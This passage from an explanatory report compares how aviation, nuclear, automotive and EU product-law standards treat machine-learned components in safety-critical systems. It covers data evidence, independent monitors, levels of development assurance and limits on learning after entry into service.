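This use of a list is more realistic than a conventional failure-mode table because nobody has to claim that the list is complete. But the company must show that the missing entries are rare, and the calculations on accident-free testing indicate how much driving that could take.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It adds work on setting safety requirements for a learned component, selecting and checking its data, and arguing that the evidence supports those requirements. It also covers monitoring in service and reassessment after changes. Under this approach, a learned component may perform a safety function if the argument is good enough, and that argument can include a separate monitor. A PAS (publicly available specification) is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

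### Aviation asks for evidence about training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed the most extensive rules for learned components in aircraft. It published them as detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety and wants to extend them later to other parts of aviation. They were still a proposal in September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

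In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that a developer must define the component's purpose and operating domain, and link the evidence to the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment. The evidence includes how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the operating domain, and how well the network copes with situations outside its training examples. EASA emphasises this evidence because a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training.

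The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the component. EASA distinguishes four levels of AI, from systems that only gather or analyse information to advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. Its second concept paper, published in 2024, gives guidance up to the level at which AI makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. A proposed third paper followed in June 2026.

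After approval, EASA wants the operator to detect worsening performance and changes in the incoming data, and to manage updates. This monitoring might reveal over several weeks that a network has become less accurate, but unlike a safety monitor, it would not stop an aircraft from leaving the taxiway. Separate protection still affects how much evidence is needed, at least for AI tools that approved organizations use in their work. Such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

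Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly developing a more specific guideline, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their committee's presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), starts from the problem Cofer raised, that engineers cannot trace a network back to requirements.

The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need and treats the group as one unit for assurance. Its first issue has strict limits:

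- The model must learn from labelled examples before it enters service and must not learn afterwards.
- The unit's development assurance level must be no higher than C. Aviation uses five such levels, from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for failures with no safety effect.
- Engineers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, which works out the effect of losing or corrupting each function. If it leads to a level above C for the learned unit, they cannot use the guideline.

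The second limit applies to the learned unit, not directly to the aircraft function it serves. ARP4754, the general guideline for aircraft systems, allows a component to have a lower level than its function if an independent part meets the highest level. A level C network could therefore, in principle, contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if an independent level A part could prevent the catastrophe. The design would depend on that conventional part much as Simplex depends on its backup.

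The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or neither, so a retrained model would need to qualify again. The ban on learning in service prevents a network from drifting from the version that engineers tested, but it does not make the next version easier to assess.

The 2021 edition of ASTM International's F3269 follows the run-time assurance approach described earlier. It allows a main function of any complexity and calls for the strongest evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup. Retraining the main function need not invalidate that evidence, as long as the monitor's assumptions do not depend on how the network behaves. Retraining can still change how often the backup has to act.

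In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the joint guideline in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) should follow in June 2027. The guideline will exclude controllers trained this way, such as the one in the CARLA experiment, until a later issue covers the method.

### Nuclear regulators assume that the software fails

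NRC reviewers concentrate on what a software failure would do to the plant, and they do not ask applicants for a complete list of software failure modes. They take this approach because, in its guidance on common-cause failure, revised in May 2024, the NRC accepts that nobody can fully test digital systems or know all their failure mechanisms, except for a few relatively simple designs. The NRC also accepts that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

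Suppose that all four channels of a protection system run the same program and contain the same defect. The applicant assumes that the defect disables all four during an accident, without having to say which inputs would trigger it. The applicant then has to show one of the following:

- design measures can reasonably prevent the failure
- other equipment or the operators can limit its effects
- the failure does not add significantly to the plant's risk

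If a failure is significant and the other measures are not good enough, the plant must have a *diverse* means of protection, one that is unlikely to fail from the same cause. This can be a different system that trips the reactor, or one that performs another function with the same benefit. It does not have to be safety-grade, but it must be reliable enough for the job. The control room also needs displays and manual controls, independent of the digital system, for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant offers an equally safe alternative.

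The applicant also has to consider spurious actions caused by a shared defect. The NRC treats these as events that could start an accident, much as false angle-of-attack data did on Flight 72.

The guidance defines "software" broadly enough to include a neural network. It also affects learned controllers that have no safety role. If a trip signal can reach its valve only through control equipment, reviewers check that everything on that path belongs in the highest category of safety significance. A plant that routed the signal through its learned feedwater controller would lose the main advantage of keeping the controller outside the safety system. Equipment that does not perform a safety-related function but can directly change the reactor's power falls into a lower category, which requires less analysis.

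In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published general principles for AI in nuclear applications. Under these principles, the care required depends on the consequences of a failure and how autonomous the system is. The NRC has no equivalent of EASA's detailed proposal for learned components.

IEEE 603, the standard behind the rule on shared channels, is also under revision. The IEEE Power and Energy Society plans to extend it to reactors not cooled by ordinary water and to endorse methods that take account of risk, but gives no publication date. Such methods suit equipment with known failure rates. For a learned component, they would depend on failure probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well, so the NRC's assumption that the software fails would be a safer starting point.

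### European product law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, allows a learned component to perform a safety function. However, an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, while manufacturers of other machinery can often assess their own products. The risk assessment must consider how the behaviour may evolve after sale. The machine must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must always be able to correct it. A fence or a conventional limit on movement could help meet these requirements.

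"Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear that the term covers a network whose parameters the manufacturer fixes before sale, although its behaviour also comes from machine learning. The distinction matters commercially because it could determine whether the product needs an outside assessment.

The EU's AI Act has wider requirements for high-risk systems, including products in which AI serves as a safety component. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a manufacturer could retrain within agreed limits without a new assessment.

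Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Aviation is handled separately. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation law, and EASA writes the detailed rules.

### How the approaches compare

| Document | Status in December 2026 | May a learned component perform the safety function? | Main support for safety |
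|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | 2016 edition current | No specific rules; a learned controller may stay outside it | Separate safety system and limits on credit |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Awaiting publication | Class I; class II with TS 22440 | Development process and failure analysis |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current | No specific rules | Failure analysis, or an independent monitor |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Yes, with a sufficient argument | Search for triggering conditions, data and testing |
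| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Yes, with evidence to match the risk | Data, training and performance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Up to level C, with no learning in service | Data, training and performance |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition | The learned part stays outside the monitor and backup | Independent monitor |
| NRC guidance on common-cause failure | 2024 revision current | No specific rules | Assumed failure and diverse protection |
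| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Yes, with outside assessment if self-evolving | Risk assessment and limits on behaviour |
| AI Act | Product duties from August 2028 | Yes | Risk management, data and records |

ISO 26262 makes the most direct use of failure modes, but none of these documents accepts a finished list of them as sufficient evidence for a learned component. The process and nuclear industries rely mainly on separate protection systems because a plant can usually shut down. Cars and aircraft have fewer simple safe states and more need for learned perception, which helps explain why the newer automotive and aviation documents address data and training instead.

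### Objections to the new standards

Khlaaf objects to ordinary software standards because careful development does not determine what a network learns. The same objection applies to good records of data and training. EASA partly answers this objection by also asking for tests of the finished model, but those tests can still miss a dangerous situation that the developers did not anticipate and the data does not include.

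The joint aviation committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but this is too simple. Errors can occur together, as in Pai's sign example, and a better controller can leave its monitor with harder hazards, as in the CARLA experiment. A threshold for the learned unit helps its developers, but whoever approves the aircraft or car needs results for the whole system.

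The same experiment exposes a weakness in regression testing. Engineers could repeat every old test on a retrained controller, find an improvement, and not notice that the monitor now handles a smaller share of the hazards. Tests under the new IEC requirement would catch this only if they included the monitor and the kinds of hazard that the new controller creates. Requiring this would make each retraining more expensive, but it would address an effect that researchers have observed.

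People in the industry also disagree about what a learned component is. EUROCAE says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while its joint committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. The committee is right that a fixed network can be tested and controlled like other software, but "correct" is an awkward word for a component that has no full specification and that everyone expects to make some errors.

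Manufacturers have reasons to want fewer restrictions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. A helicopter pilot may need that help most when an error would be worst, so a level C limit could exclude the most valuable uses. The first ballot on the joint guideline drew about 1,800 comments, but the total does not show how many people wanted looser rules and how many wanted stricter ones.

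Regulators do not yet have an established method to justify lifting the limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still finds uncertainty about how to use learned components and certify them with confidence. Human supervision is not an easy substitute. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, as the Tempe crash had already shown.
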